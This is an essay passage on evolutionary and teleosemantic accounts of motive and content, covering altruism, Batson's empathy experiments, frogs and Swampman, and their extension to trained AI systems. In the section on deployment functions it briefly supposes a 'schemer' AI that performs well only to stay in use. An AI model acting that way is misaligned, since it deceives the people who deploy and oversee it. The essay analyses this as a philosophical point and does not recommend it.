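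A mother who sometimes fails to feel distress still helps most of the time. Losing the belief that helping affects how she feels would do far more harm, because she would then help only by accident. The altruistic mother has no such belief to lose, which is why Stich calls this a powerful and original argument for psychological altruism.

Stich nevertheless rejects it, because of what counts as a belief. People can revise an ordinary belief in light of almost anything else they believe. Some other mental states also represent the world and guide what people do, but evidence hardly affects them, and people usually cannot detect them by introspection. Stich calls these *sub-doxastic states*, meaning states below the level of belief. One example is the rules of grammar that Noam Chomsky and his followers attribute to speakers. Someone with a completely mistaken theory of her own grammar goes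 on speaking exactly as before. The psychologists Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke similarly hold that children have innate assumptions about physical objects, which continue to affect their judgements even after they learn theories that contradict those assumptions.

Suppose the mother's expectation that she will feel bad unless she helps is a state of this kind. She still wants only pleasure and freedom from pain for their own sake, and wants to help her daughter as a means to them. But neither an elder's arguments nor repeated disappointment can change her expectation. She is therefore as reliable as the altruist, so reliability cannot explain why evolution would have produced one and not the other.

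Sober and Wilson had noticed something close to this possibility. They wrote that the hedonist's desire to help would last only if the organism were "trapped by an unalterable illusion", which they evidently thought far-fetched. Stich finds it quite plausible, since some representations that are not strictly true help their owners survive and reproduce. He concludes only that the argument leaves open the possibility that parents are hedonists.

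Stich counts the mother's desire to help as instrumental because she has it only through her desire for her own comfort, though one might object that a desire which no change of belief can remove is not a mere means. The classification does reflect a real difference, since she would lose interest in helping if she stopped minding her own pain, while the altruistic mother would still want to help. But hardly any ancestral parent can have been indifferent to pain, so this difference would rarely have affected how many grandchildren anyone had.

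Schulz (2011), in *Sober & Wilson’s evolutionary arguments for psychological altruism*, defends Sober and Wilson against Stich. He argues that some of Stich's objections rest on a confusion and that the others are too weak to establish everything Stich wants, so evolutionary theory has still advanced the debate. Stich's premises do fall short of the strongest reading of his conclusion. Sober and Wilson claimed only provisional evidence, and to remove it altogether, Stich would have to show that a hedonist with a fixed expectation was as likely to evolve as an altruist. He shows only that such a hedonist could have evolved. It is hard to say which was more likely, because both need a fixed mental state with just the right content, an expectation in the hedonist and a desire in the altruist.

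### When working out the payoff is too difficult

Schulz later worked with Gualtiero Piccinini to compare how much a helper has to know and calculate, rather than how dependable the motives are. Whether helping raises an animal's inclusive fitness depends partly on how closely related the recipient is, how likely it is to return the favour, and whether others punish those who refuse to help. No animal can work all of this out on every occasion. Evolution therefore produces shortcuts that are good enough most of the time, and different shortcuts suit different circumstances.

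Piccinini and Schulz also reject the common assumption that egoism is the default explanation of helping. Bacteria help one another without having any desires, and so do the cells of a body. Such automatic responses are older than desires and easier for evolution to produce, so if any explanation of helping should be the default, it is an automatic response. Desires become useful when conditions vary too much for automatic responses to work.

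| What produces the help | When it works well | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic response | The same action is nearly always right | Social insects cooperating with members of their colony |
| Egoistic calculation | The helper can tell whether helping will pay | A favour to someone who will have to return it |
| Innate intrinsic desire to help ("classical" altruism) | Helping pays in every generation and the occasion is easy to recognise, but the best way to help varies | A child, mate or close relative in need |
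| Intrinsic desire to help, learned through reward ("nonclassical" altruism) | Whether helping pays changes between generations but is stable within one lifetime | Group members, where some take without giving |

Wolves, vervet monkeys and vampire bats fit the description in the last row. They depend on their groups for food and protection, but individuals come and go, and some share less than they take. An animal with an innate desire to help every group member would be easy to exploit. An animal that tried to predict the return on each favour would usually lack the information to do so. Piccinini and Schulz think an animal does better by learning whom to want to help. Bonding rituals make the company of certain companions rewarding, and groups may give food, status or mates to animals that share. Each reward strengthens the desire that came before it.

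The same forager could have both kinds of altruistic desire. Her concern for her daughter might be innate, while her concern for the rest of the band grew out of years of rewarded sharing. Piccinini and Schulz see a further problem for egoism in the case of kin. Helping a sister can raise the forager's inclusive fitness while reducing her own expected number of children. If her sense of her own well-being reflects only her own reproduction, egoistic reasoning will lead her to decide against helping.

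Piccinini and Schulz describe their argument as inconclusive, and it has a gap much like the one Stich found in Sober and Wilson's. The difficulty of the calculation counts against an egoist who works out each case afresh, but an egoist with a few fixed expectations needs to calculate no more than an altruist does. She might expect, for example, that a crying relative will go on upsetting her until somebody helps. Ruling her out would require some reason to think that evolution was unlikely to produce such expectations.

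### Batson's experiments on empathy and escape

Daniel Batson tried to identify people's motives by experiment, without assumptions about evolution. He proposed the *empathy-altruism hypothesis*, that feeling sympathy and compassion for someone in need produces an intrinsic desire for that person's welfare. His experiments typically gave people an easier way than helping to get what an egoist would want, to see whether they still helped.

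Batson and four colleagues published the first experiment with "Elaine" in 1981. The participants were 44 women studying psychology. To vary empathy, the experimenters showed each student a questionnaire in which Elaine's interests and values were either close to the student's own or very different. The table shows how many students offered to take the shocks in Elaine's place.

| | Free to leave | Had to keep watching |
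|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed different from the student (less empathy) | 2 of 11 (18%) | 7 of 11 (64%) |
| Elaine seemed similar to the student (more empathy) | 10 of 11 (91%) | 9 of 11 (82%) |

Someone who wants only to stop her own distress should help less often when she can leave. The students who had little in common with Elaine followed this pattern, and those who resembled her did not. The groups were so small that one student's choice changes a group's rate by nine percentage points, but a second experiment with 48 women gave a similar result by a different method. The experimenters gave every student a harmless pill, telling some that it would make them feel uneasy and others that it would make them feel warm and sensitive. Students who attributed their unease to the pill thought the rest of what they felt was empathy, and 83% of them helped when they could leave. Students who attributed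 their warmth to the pill thought that they were mainly distressed. Of these, 33% helped when they could leave and 75% when they had to stay.

Batson's group went on to test egoistic motives other than relief from distress. One was fear of disapproval, which they tested in the experiment with Janet Arnold, and another was guilt. If people who feel empathy help to avoid guilt, a good excuse should reduce their helping. In one of five studies the group published in 1988, some students learned that most people before them had declined to help. This sharply reduced helping among students who felt little empathy, but made little difference among those who felt more.

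Another of these studies tested whether people want the satisfaction of being the one who helps. Some students expected a chance to spare another person from shocks, then learned that the person would not receive any. Among those who felt empathy, mood improved about as much as it did when they had relieved the person themselves. In Stich's altruistic model, the mother's intrinsic desire is that *she* does what is most helpful. If that were all she wanted, she would have no reason to be glad when her sister fetched the water first, but the students responded as if they wanted the other person to be safe, whoever brought it about.

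The evidence on sadness is more mixed. Robert Cialdini and his colleagues suggested that empathy makes people sad and that they help others in order to cheer themselves up. In 1988 Mark Schaller and Cialdini found that students who felt empathy helped less if they expected to hear a comedy tape soon afterwards. A year later, Batson's group ran similar experiments in which they led students to expect that a film would improve their mood. They found no drop in helping.

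Sober and Wilson accept that Batson refuted several simple forms of egoism, but they do not think the experiments settle the matter, because an egoist can always add a further assumption. For example, the egoist could assume that students who felt for Elaine expected to keep remembering her after they left. Batson replied in 2000 that existing experiments had already ruled out the explanations Sober and Wilson offered, and that he knew of no plausible egoistic explanation for the evidence as a whole.

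In 2009 Eric Stocks, David Lishner and Stephanie Decker tested the assumption about memory directly. Students heard a broadcast about another student in need. Some expected a training procedure that would erase their memory of the broadcast, and others expected one that would preserve it. Students who felt little empathy helped less if they expected to forget, while those who felt a lot of empathy helped about as much either way. The experiment works only if the students believed that the procedure could erase a memory, but it comes close to the condition that the forager "can walk away and forget".

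Sober and Wilson's evolutionary argument is hard to reconcile with their objection to Batson's experiments. The argument assumes that a mother who helps only for relief will stop when helping fails to bring it. Batson makes much the same assumption about a student who helps only for relief, who should leave when leaving brings it more easily. If a defender of egoism can explain the experimental result by adding a belief about painful memories, she can also answer the evolutionary argument by adding a fixed expectation that helping will bring relief, as Stich does. A psychologist can at least design a new study to test the added belief, but nobody can check what ancestral parents expected to feel.

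### Altruism that culture might explain

All of Batson's participants were American and nearly all were college students. Stich (2016), in *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism*, accepts for the sake of argument that they were psychological altruists and asks what follows about everyone else. Joseph Henrich and two colleagues had shown in 2010 that people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies are often unusual by world standards, and that American students are often unusual even among them. Altruism might therefore be common in some places and almost unknown in others, like skill at throwing an American football. If so, a complete explanation would have to include the history and customs of the societies in which people are altruistic, as well as biological evolution.

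Cultural selection for helping others can produce concern for others only if a culture can give people new intrinsic desires. Stich suggests that instrumental desires can persist after people lose the beliefs that produced them. He imagines Emma, who obeyed her community's norms as a child because she thought God would punish her otherwise. She no longer believes that anyone will punish her, but she still wants to obey some of the norms, and not as a means to anything else. Cases like Emma's should be common unless the mind keeps a record of why it formed each desire and deletes the desire when the reason disappears.

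The philosopher Chandra Sripada has a theory of why people might have evolved to acquire desires in this way. Several sets of norms may serve a community equally well, but each person does better by following the set that everyone else follows. Selection could therefore have favoured a mechanism that detects the local norms and produces an intrinsic desire to comply with them. If the forager's band has a norm of feeding the hungry, she will come to want to feed them. A woman in another band, with the same inherited mechanism, might want to help only her in-laws, or might acquire no desire to help. Stich says that people who act on such desires to help are psychological altruists. On this theory, selection favoured the ability to acquire norms, and only the history of the band explains why its norms include feeding the hungry.

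A desire of this kind may not always be a desire for somebody's welfare. The forager may want the hungry man to be well, or she may want to do what people in her band do when someone is hungry. If a fallen shelter trapped him and the band had no norm about that, her response would help to tell which she wanted. She would try to free him if she cared about him, but would have no reason to if she cared only about following the band's norms.

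Stich allows that culture does not explain all altruism, and that some intrinsic desires, perhaps including parents' concern for their children, are innate and have an ordinary evolutionary explanation. To find out how much altruism culture explains, researchers would need to learn much more about the helping norms of other societies and run versions of Batson's experiments that make sense there.

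### How the alternatives affect the odds

Sober and Wilson start from an effect that selection favoured, dependable care, and infer the motive most likely to have produced it. The strength of this inference depends on which motives ancestral parents could have had. In the first two rows of the table, we assume that every lineage has hedonistic parents and that, where altruistic parents are also present, their greater reliability lets them take over nine times in ten. These rows differ only in how often altruistic parents appear. The last row replaces the ordinary hedonists with the kind Stich describes, who are as reliable as altruists, so either type is equally likely to take over.

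| Variants present among ancestral parents | Chance that altruistic parents take over |
|---|---|
| Ordinary hedonists in every lineage, altruists in every lineage | 90% |
| Ordinary hedonists in every lineage, altruists in one lineage in ten | 9% |
| Hedonists with fixed expectations in every lineage, altruists in every lineage | 50% |

Every row has the same selection explanation, that selection favoured parents who dependably cared for their children, yet the chance that those parents have intrinsic concern ranges from 9% to 90%. Sober and Wilson's argument therefore depends on their claim about availability, which they support mainly by saying they see no reason to think otherwise. Better support would have to come from studies of how brains develop and how other animals' motives work.

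Even so, an observer can learn more from the selection explanation than from the mother's behaviour. Someone who has watched her nurse her daughter for years knows she is dependable in the situations that have come up, but those may not include a winter in which nursing brought her no relief. Over thousands of generations, many parents will have lived through such a winter, and hedonists who learned from it that helping does not bring relief would have tended to leave fewer descendants. The observer therefore has some reason to doubt that the mother helps because of an ordinary belief that it will make her feel better. But the history gives no similar reason to doubt that she has an expectation of relief that experience cannot change, because parents with such an expectation would have kept nursing their children through such a winter too.

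## Does what a state was selected for settle what it is about?

So far, the history of a disposition has served only as evidence of motive. Sober, Wilson and Stich all assumed that the mother's desire already had its content, and treated evolution as a clue to what that content was. Other philosophers hold that history is part of what gives a mental state its content. If they are right, a full explanation of what the forager's desire is for has to include what such desires did for her ancestors.

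Philosophers call this approach *teleosemantics*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes its main versions, which all start from biological functions. A feature's *etiological function* is the effect for which selection or learning favoured it in the past. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because hearts exist today because of the pumping. Recent history counts for more than remote history, so a penguin's flippers no longer have the function of flight, although they descend from wings. Learning can also give a feature a function, because reward preserves some habits and connections for their effects.

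### Room for error

The main attraction of teleosemantics is that it explains how a thought can be wrong. If a thought were about whatever causes it, no thought could be wrong. Suppose Joan sees a small fox at dusk and thinks there is a cat in the garden. Since a fox caused her thought, the thought would be about cats or small foxes, so it would be true. Any other cause would become part of its content in the same way.

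Fred Dretske, one of the founders of teleosemantics, began with a similar problem. He said that a signal *indicates* food only if, given the signal and normal background conditions, the probability of food is 1, so nothing can indicate falsely in this sense. But a signal can have the function of indicating food and fail to perform it. A damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin when it cannot secrete any. Similarly, Joan's thought can have the function of indicating cats even when a fox sets it off. A thought's function provides a standard for what is supposed to produce it, which we can't get from what actually produces it. Teleosemantic theorists use "supposed to" descriptively, without implying that anyone ought to do anything.

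### The frog and the fly

The standard test case is a frog that darts out its tongue at small, dark, moving things, which are usually flies it can eat. A signal in the frog's visual system triggers the tongue strike. The table lists three candidates for what the signal means and, for each, the cases in which the frog would be mistaken.

| What the signal means | A fly passes | A small edible beetle passes | A small dark pellet flies past | A brain-damaged frog snaps at a hand |
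|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There is a fly" | correct | mistaken | mistaken | mistaken |
| "There is food" | correct | correct | mistaken | mistaken |
| "There is something small, dark and moving" | correct | correct | correct | mistaken |

The frog snaps in all four cases, whatever the signal means. The rows of the forager's table predicted different behaviour, but the frog's rows differ only in which snaps count as errors. If a signal's function fixes its content, the frog's selection history should determine which row is correct.

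Jerry Fodor, a critic of teleosemantics, argued that what a state was selected for cannot settle what it is about. If every small, dark, moving thing in the frog's past was a fly, and every fly was small, dark and moving, then catching one was catching the other. It is then equally true that selection favoured a fly detector and that it favoured a detector of small dark things. Karen Neander described a related problem that remains even if the two did not always coincide. Selection favours a trait for a whole chain of effects. In her example, a change in the haemoglobin of some antelopes let them take up more oxygen, which let them live on higher ground, where they found better pasture and so had more young. Similarly, selection favoured the frog's detector for responding to small dark things, for leading the frog to catch them, for feeding it and for helping it to breed.

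This is a case of *underdetermination*, in which the available facts fit two or more incompatible answers. Usually we could look for more facts, but if the frog's history gives its signal content, and that history fits all three rows, there may be none left to find. A teleosemantic theory therefore needs a rule for which part of the history determines the content.

Ruth Millikan's rule bases a signal's meaning on how the organism uses it. She treats every representation as a message from a *producer* to a *consumer*. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. Diving helped ancestral beavers when there was danger nearby and otherwise wasted energy, so the slap means danger. In the frog, the visual system produces the signal and the tongue mechanism consumes it. The mechanism's function is to feed the frog. When it did so, the signal coincided with food, so the signal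 means "food". Under this rule, the signal isn't about the light that enters the frog's eye, because light doesn't feed a frog.

This answer can make the content too specific. A frog does not benefit from catching an infected fly, or a healthy one when a crow is nearby, so perhaps the signal means "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan replies that the frog's visual system cannot have the function of signalling the absence of infection or crows, because it has no way of responding to either. Some critics also think her answer fits badly with the science of vision, in which the brain represents an object's visible features before properties that cannot be seen, such as whether it is nutritious.

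The philosopher Paul Pietroski invented creatures called kimu to show another problem with Millikan's rule. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state, B, that occurs when they see red. They enjoy being in B, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to look at the sunrise or some red flowers. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn. The climbers escape them, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, B means that there are no snorf here, because the absence of snorf made climbing beneficial. Pietroski thinks it obvious that the kimu want to see red. They may never have seen a snorf, and they would hurry towards a red flag even if it were planted in a crowd of snorf. Millikan accepts that B represents the absence of snorf. She argues that a state can represent something other than what triggers it. Otherwise, she says,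 no tortoise could think of a leaf as food, because nutritional value can't be seen.

Neander instead determines what a state is about by what its producer was selected to respond to. A visual system has the function of responding to something by going into a certain state, and selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that no ancestor had. Frogs' eyes responded to small, dark, moving things but never to nutritional value or to membership in the order of flies, so on Neander's rule the signal means something small, dark and moving. By the same reasoning, the kimu's B means red. Frogs' eyes also responded to light, but only as a means of responding to the object, so Neander excludes light from the content.

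One drawback of Neander's rule is that it implies a healthy frog makes no mistake when it swallows a useless pellet. Another is that she offers the rule only for sensory states. Thoughts about tomorrow are not caused by tomorrow's events, so they need a different theory. Desires also need one. The forager wants the hungry man to eat before he has eaten, so his eating cannot have caused her desire.

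Manolo Martínez concludes that the frog's signal means "fly", because being a fly explains why the useful and the visible features occur together. Daniel Dennett and others think the signal has no precise content and don't see this as a problem. Such vagueness might be acceptable in a frog, but the question about the forager was whether she wants another person's welfare or her own relief, and a theory that leaves this vague doesn't answer it.

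### What a desire is for

David Papineau's theory applies most directly to goals, because it starts with desires. He holds that a desire is for whatever effect it has the function of producing. It has this function either because natural selection favoured the ability to form such desires for producing that effect, or because the effect was rewarding and learning reinforced the desire. On his view, beliefs get their content from desires. If you go to the fridge because you want food, the belief you act on is that the fridge contains food, because that would make the trip succeed.

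Critics point to desires that cannot have got their content through selection. A man who wants to bury his broken iPhone under a magnolia tree probably has no ancestors who benefited from wanting the same, and a wish for sunny weather has never caused sunny weather. Papineau can answer that people build such desires from concepts that acquired their content in simpler desires, but he would have to explain in detail how this works.

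A desire also has many effects. Wanting food leads to reaching, eating, absorbing nutrients and eventually having more descendants, and selection favoured the desire because of all these effects. Papineau identifies what a desire is for by its *specific function*, roughly the most immediate effect that is the desire's own contribution. Absorbing nutrients is the gut's job, so the desire is for food. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers still disagree about whether this fully solves the problem.

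We can test the theory on two mothers: an altruist who wants her daughter to be well and a hedonist who wants relief from her own distress. In both family lines, selection favoured the desire because it led mothers to nurse sick children. If a desire were for the effect that selection favoured, both mothers would want their daughters to be well, and nobody could be a hedonist about parental care.

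Papineau can avoid this result. The second mother's desire for relief makes her nurse her daughter, but it also makes her pull her hand out of the fire and drink when she is thirsty. All these actions bring relief, and only one involves her daughter. The theory can therefore distinguish the two mothers, but only with information about how many different behaviors a single desire produces in each of them. That information concerns the proximate mechanism and is not part of the selection explanation, which is that parents who nursed their children left more descendants.

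### A duplicate with no history

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, an exact physical copy of Davidson that forms when particles collide by an enormous coincidence. Swampman talks as Davidson does, and Davidson's friends notice no difference. But Swampman has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so none of his parts has an etiological function. On the standard teleosemantic theories, he therefore has no beliefs or desires.

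Many people find this hard to accept. Neander answered that we judge Swampman by a habit that serves us well elsewhere, because in nature anything so intricately organised has a history of selection. She and Millikan also compared their theories to the discovery that water is H₂O. In 1700 it seemed possible for water to be something other than H₂O, but it was not. The nature of thought may likewise be a kind of history, which intuition cannot reveal. Papineau makes the weaker claim that teleosemantics describes what beliefs and desires are in the actual world, which an imaginary creature cannot refute. Other philosophers keep the link between content and function but drop the history. Bence Nanay, for example, holds that a trait's function is whatever it could do that would contribute to the organism's fitness.

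A similar question arises about organs. Ramana, a participant in the online *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, considers "swamp hearts", which pump but have no evolutionary past. Ramana thinks we would miss the point of caring about functions if we denied that these hearts have the function of pumping.

A chance copy of the forager would have no past, but she would act as the forager does in every column of the table. How much her lack of a past matters depends on why we want to know what her thoughts are about. Someone deciding whether to rely on her next winter could ignore it. A theorist who wanted a standard for when her thoughts are mistaken might still need the past she lacks.

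### Training as a source of functions

Several philosophers have applied these theories to AI, because training also keeps features because of their effects. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue that a configuration of a network's adjustable numbers has the function of doing whatever reduced errors in training. They don't think it matters that mutations are random while training adjusts the numbers to reduce errors, since evolution and training both create a standard of normal and abnormal working.

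One of their examples is Othello-GPT, a language model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The model was never given a board or the rules. The researchers trained a second program to classify each square as black, white or empty from the model's internal activity, and it was wrong only 1.7% of the time. When they altered this activity, the model's predicted moves changed accordingly. Training had favoured only correct predictions of the next move, but keeping track of the board was a good way to make them. On a teleosemantic view, this activity is therefore about the board, even though the training objective referred only to lists of moves.

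Tracking a board is more like having a belief than having a goal. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that reinforcement learning gives rise to goals and supervised learning does not. In supervised learning, the training procedure compares each output with the correct one. AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, learned to label photographs this way. Parts of it acquired functions, such as picking out pandas, but its answer to one photograph had no effect on which photograph came next. DQN, a 2015 system, learned to play Atari games by reinforcement learning. It received the change in score instead of the correct move, and each move affected what it saw next. To do well, it had to make moves that scored nothing but led to points later.

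DQN keeps an estimate, *Q*(*s*, *a*), of the total points to expect after making move *a* in situation *s*. After each move it adjusts the estimate in the direction of this error:

*R* + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Here *R* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new situation, *a*′ is the best move available there, and *γ* is a number that discounts later rewards. Suppose the program in the simulated band learns this way, with all its estimates starting at zero, *γ* set to 0.9, and each correction applied in full. Handing over a berry in camp earns 1 point and ends the day. Walking to the river earns nothing, but fishing there earns 10 points and ends the day. The first time the program fishes, the error is 10 + 0 − 0 = 10, so its estimate for fishing becomes 10. The next time it walks to the river, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so its estimate for walking becomes 9. Its estimate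 for handing over a berry can never exceed 1, so it chooses to walk to the river.

The program has learned to walk to the river because of what walking leads to. For Butlin, this makes the walk an action with a goal, because a system is an agent and has goals if its outputs come from a learning process that accounts for how each output affects later inputs and works to increase some kind of feedback over whole episodes.

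Suppose developers record this program and train a second one to match the recorded moves. The second program walks to the river at the same moments. Butlin discusses such mimics and concludes that they are not agents. The later reward explains why the recordings include the walk, but that reward played no part in the mimic's own training. The two programs have the same dispositions, but only the one with the right history has a goal.

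Butlin's goals are standards by which a system's actions succeed or fail. He adds that he is not describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or the difference between goal-directed and habitual behaviour in animals. A learned goal differs from a goal in his sense because it depends only on the system's dispositions. If the river dried up, both programs might walk to it anyway, or both might look for other ways to feed the band. In either case, only one would have a goal in Butlin's sense.

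Butlin also argued in 2022 that language models trained only to predict the next word are not agents, because their predictions in training do not affect what they read next. His argument doesn't cover the many newer models that developers also train with rewards on multi-step tasks, which are much better candidates for agency by his criteria.

### What a language model's words are about

The same training raises the question of whether a language model's states can be about anything outside language. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that they can if causal links let the states carry information about things in the world, and learning or selection gave them the function of carrying it. These links can run through other people. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can still think about it because we learned of it from people who learned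 of it from others. Similarly, a language model learns from what people wrote.

It is harder to show that a language model has the right function. When a model predicts the next word, it succeeds or fails by a standard within language. Coelho Mollo and Millière find a standard outside language in *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People rank several of the model's answers to the same question, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and further training adjusts the first model to produce answers that the second would rank highly. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that if the instructions tell people to prefer truthful answers, the model acquires the function of producing true statements, and so misrepresents the world when it produces a false one. They do not claim that such a model understands anything.

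Training raises the same difficulty as the frog. People can only reward answers they believe are true. When they are right, the answers they reward are both true and believed, just as every fly in the frog's past was also a small dark thing. Anyone who says that the function is truth has to explain why the accuracy of the answers, rather than people's belief in them, accounts for which tendencies the training kept. When people were wrong, only their belief accounts for it. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that a direct link to things in the world is what matters, but regards the problem as unsolved.

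A 2026 conference paper, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, argues that philosophers have borrowed the wrong kind of function from biology. AI systems are artefacts, so their functions can come from people's purposes. A system has the *deployment function* of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. A chatbot deployed to answer factual questions has that function, even if its training rewarded only predicting words.

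A part can have a function even if the engineers do not know how it works. Roman concrete lasts unusually well in seawater because minerals in it form plates that resist cracking. The Romans did not know this, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, and the minerals help it do so. According to the paper, resisting cracks is therefore the minerals' function. In the same way, a component of a neural network can have the function of carrying information about something because this helps the network do what people use it for. If the component fails to carry that information correctly, it misrepresents, so deployment functions leave as much room for error as etiological ones. The paper argues for using deployment functions because researchers who examine a network usually want to know how it performs its present task, regardless of what its training selected for.

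This may be a good way to decide what counts as a fault, but it is less helpful for predicting what a system will do. Suppose one company uses the sharing program as a companion for players and another uses an exact copy to test how players react to gifts. The copies have different deployment functions, but they will make the same moves in the same scene. Even a schemer, which performs well only to stay in use, would have the function of helping people as long as people used it for that.

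### Are moral judgements about cooperation?

If functions can fix content, they might also settle what moral judgements are about. William Harms, in *Adaptation and Moral Realism* (2000), argued that Millikan's theory gives evolved signals, including moral judgements, objective truth conditions that depend on the history of the signalling system. Kim Sterelny and Ben Fraser, in *Evolution and Moral Realism* (2017), proposed that moral facts are facts about cooperation and the practices that support or undermine it. They call this at most a partial vindication of morality, because helping people track such facts is only part of how moral thinking evolved.

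The reasoning is the same as for the beaver's tail slap. Judging that sharing is right led people to share and to praise others who shared. This benefited them when sharing supported cooperation, so the judgement is about whether sharing supports cooperation.

But something's function can differ from its subject. A lullaby's function is to get a child to sleep, though its words may be about a cradle in a treetop. Similarly, a belief that ghosts punish the stingy might spread because it supports cooperation, by making a whole band share its food, but it would still be about ghosts.

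A teleosemantic theorist can reply that a state's benefit does not by itself settle what the state is about. On this view, a state is about the condition that had to hold for it to bring the benefit in the normal way. The ghost belief would keep people sharing whether or not there were ghosts, so it must get its content from its parts, such as the concept of a ghost, which have histories of their own. Likewise, the moral judgement "Sharing is right" might have kept people sharing whatever the facts about cooperation were, in which case its content would depend on the history of the concept of rightness. Sterelny and Fraser therefore also need to claim that moral judgements were useful because they were accurate. They argue for this by comparing true moral beliefs to a map that helps people find their way through social life.

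We also have to choose among benefits, as we did with the frog. Moral feeling helped tribes defeat their rivals in Darwin's account, and helped people keep good partners in Baumard, André and Sperber's. Suppose a band becomes more united by tormenting a captive. One member agrees that the custom helps the band cooperate but still thinks it wrong. If "wrong" means harmful to cooperation, she contradicts herself. A defender of that definition can reply that she just doesn't know what wrongness is, as people once didn't know what water is. But chemists found one substance that explained how water behaves, while the evolutionary accounts of morality offer several benefits, and these do not always favour the same acts.

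### Present dispositions instead of history

The main rival to teleosemantics is *interpretationism*, which holds that a creature has whatever beliefs and desires appear in the best overall interpretation of how it behaves and would behave, regardless of its history. In Dennett's version, the *intentional stance*, we assume that the creature is mostly rational, work out which beliefs and desires would make sense of its behaviour, and use them to predict what it will do next. Davidson also tied content to interpretation, but his theory required a history too, which is why Swampman was a problem for him.

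Interpretationists can explain error without functions. When Joan sees the fox, she calls "here, kitty" and fetches the cat food, and she is startled when the animal turns its head. Her surprise would make no sense if she had believed only that it was either a cat or a small fox, so the best interpretation is that she wrongly believed it was a cat. Interpretationists can also say that Swampman has beliefs, that the kimu want to see red, and that Butlin's mimic has the same goals as the system it copies, if either has any.

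For an interpretationist, what the forager wants depends on what she would do in each column of the table, including situations that will never arise. So there can be a fact about what she wants even if nobody can discover it. The selection explanation may still be evidence of what she would do.

Interpretationism has its own problems. Two interpretations may make equally good sense of everything a creature would do, and interpretationists then have to say that neither is the correct one. They also ignore how behaviour is produced. Ned Block imagined a machine that answers every possible remark by looking up a stored reply. Interpretationists would attribute to it the same beliefs as a person with all the same dispositions, though the machine does nothing that resembles thinking.

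Some systems may also behave too inconsistently to have goals at all. Goldstein and Levinstein think the crucial question about language models is whether their outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them. In 2024 they found the evidence from games suggestive but not decisive. An interpretationist would want to know, for example, whether a model still pursues the same result when someone rewords the request, and could not learn this directly from the model's training history.

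### From a function to a prediction

Even if a system has the function of promoting some result, we cannot infer that it will pursue that result in new situations, as Dretske's best-known example shows. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that draw them towards magnetic north. In their home waters this leads them down into sediment with little oxygen, where they can survive. The magnets plausibly have the function of taking the bacteria to such places. But a bar magnet held nearby can lead them upwards to their death. The magnets are working just as they did in the bacteria's ancestors, but the pull no longer leads to safety.

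A broken mechanism would also fail, but it would keep its function. Teleosemantics can explain error only because having a function does not guarantee performing it. For the same reason, we cannot predict what a mechanism will do from its function alone.

Millikan could still predict what the kimu will do by saying that they want to avoid snorf and that the red flag makes them mistake a crowd of snorf for a safe place. But to make this prediction she has to know that red triggers B, which is a fact about the proximate mechanism. Once we know that, we can make the same prediction by saying that the kimu like to see red. The two descriptions do suggest different behavior later on. A creature that wanted to avoid snorf should leave once it learned what they were, but the kimu, as Pietroski describes them, would stay and look at the flag.

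To get from the function to the prediction, we would also need to know that the system can reach X in more than one way and can switch when one way fails. Nicholas Shea builds part of this into his version of teleosemantics by requiring that a system produce its result robustly, meaning in response to a range of inputs and in a range of conditions. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes does not meet this requirement, but one that also closes them when the light changes barely meets it. Such a system is more likely to succeed in a new situation, at least when the change disrupts only one of its routes. If a bacterium also moved away from light, it might turn back from the bar magnet by day, though not at night. We could not learn whether it had this second response just from knowing that its magnets' function is to lead it to safety.

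## Why can selection favour agents whose goal differs from the selection criterion?

Selection favoured Dretske's bacteria for reaching safe sediment, but they get there by following a magnetic pull. The *selection criterion* is the quantity that decides which variants spread, such as the number of descendants in evolution or the score in training. An agent with goals may also do better by this criterion if it pursues a stand-in. Pursuing the criterion itself would do at least as well as pursuing anything else only if the agent could see far enough ahead, remember enough and learn fast enough.

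Suppose an agent lives for two steps. On each step it can eat a berry, which adds 1 to its fitness. On the first step it can instead pick up a tool, which adds nothing, but using the tool on the second step adds 10. The agent looks only one step ahead and takes the action with the highest immediate reward. If its reward is simply fitness, it compares 1 for the berry with 0 for the tool, eats a berry on both steps and ends with 2. If it also gets an internal reward of 2 for picking up the tool, it compares 1 with 2, takes the tool, uses it and ends with 10. The second agent ends with five times as much fitness because it values picking up the tool, even though doing so adds no fitness itself.

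An agent that looked two steps ahead would not need the internal reward, because it would choose 0 + 10 over 1 + 1. An agent with many lives to practise in would not need it either. The fishing program in the last section, for example, needed no extra reward for walking to the river, because it had many days to discover the fish.

### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, stated the general problem. Take an agent that learns by reinforcement during its life, and a set of internal rewards *R* that evolution or a designer could give it at birth. The *optimal reward problem* is to find

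*R*<sub>best</sub> = arg max<sub>*R*</sub> E[*F*(*h*)]

Here *h* is the history of one life: everything that happens as the agent learns with reward *R* in an environment drawn at random from those it might be born into. *F*(*h*) is the fitness of that life, E is the average over environments and chance events, and "arg max" picks the *R* with the highest average. The agent learns to get *R*, and *F* is computed only afterwards, to score that life. Since fitness itself is one of the candidate rewards, *R*<sub>best</sub> can never do worse than fitness, but it still had to be shown that *R*<sub>best</sub> can do better.

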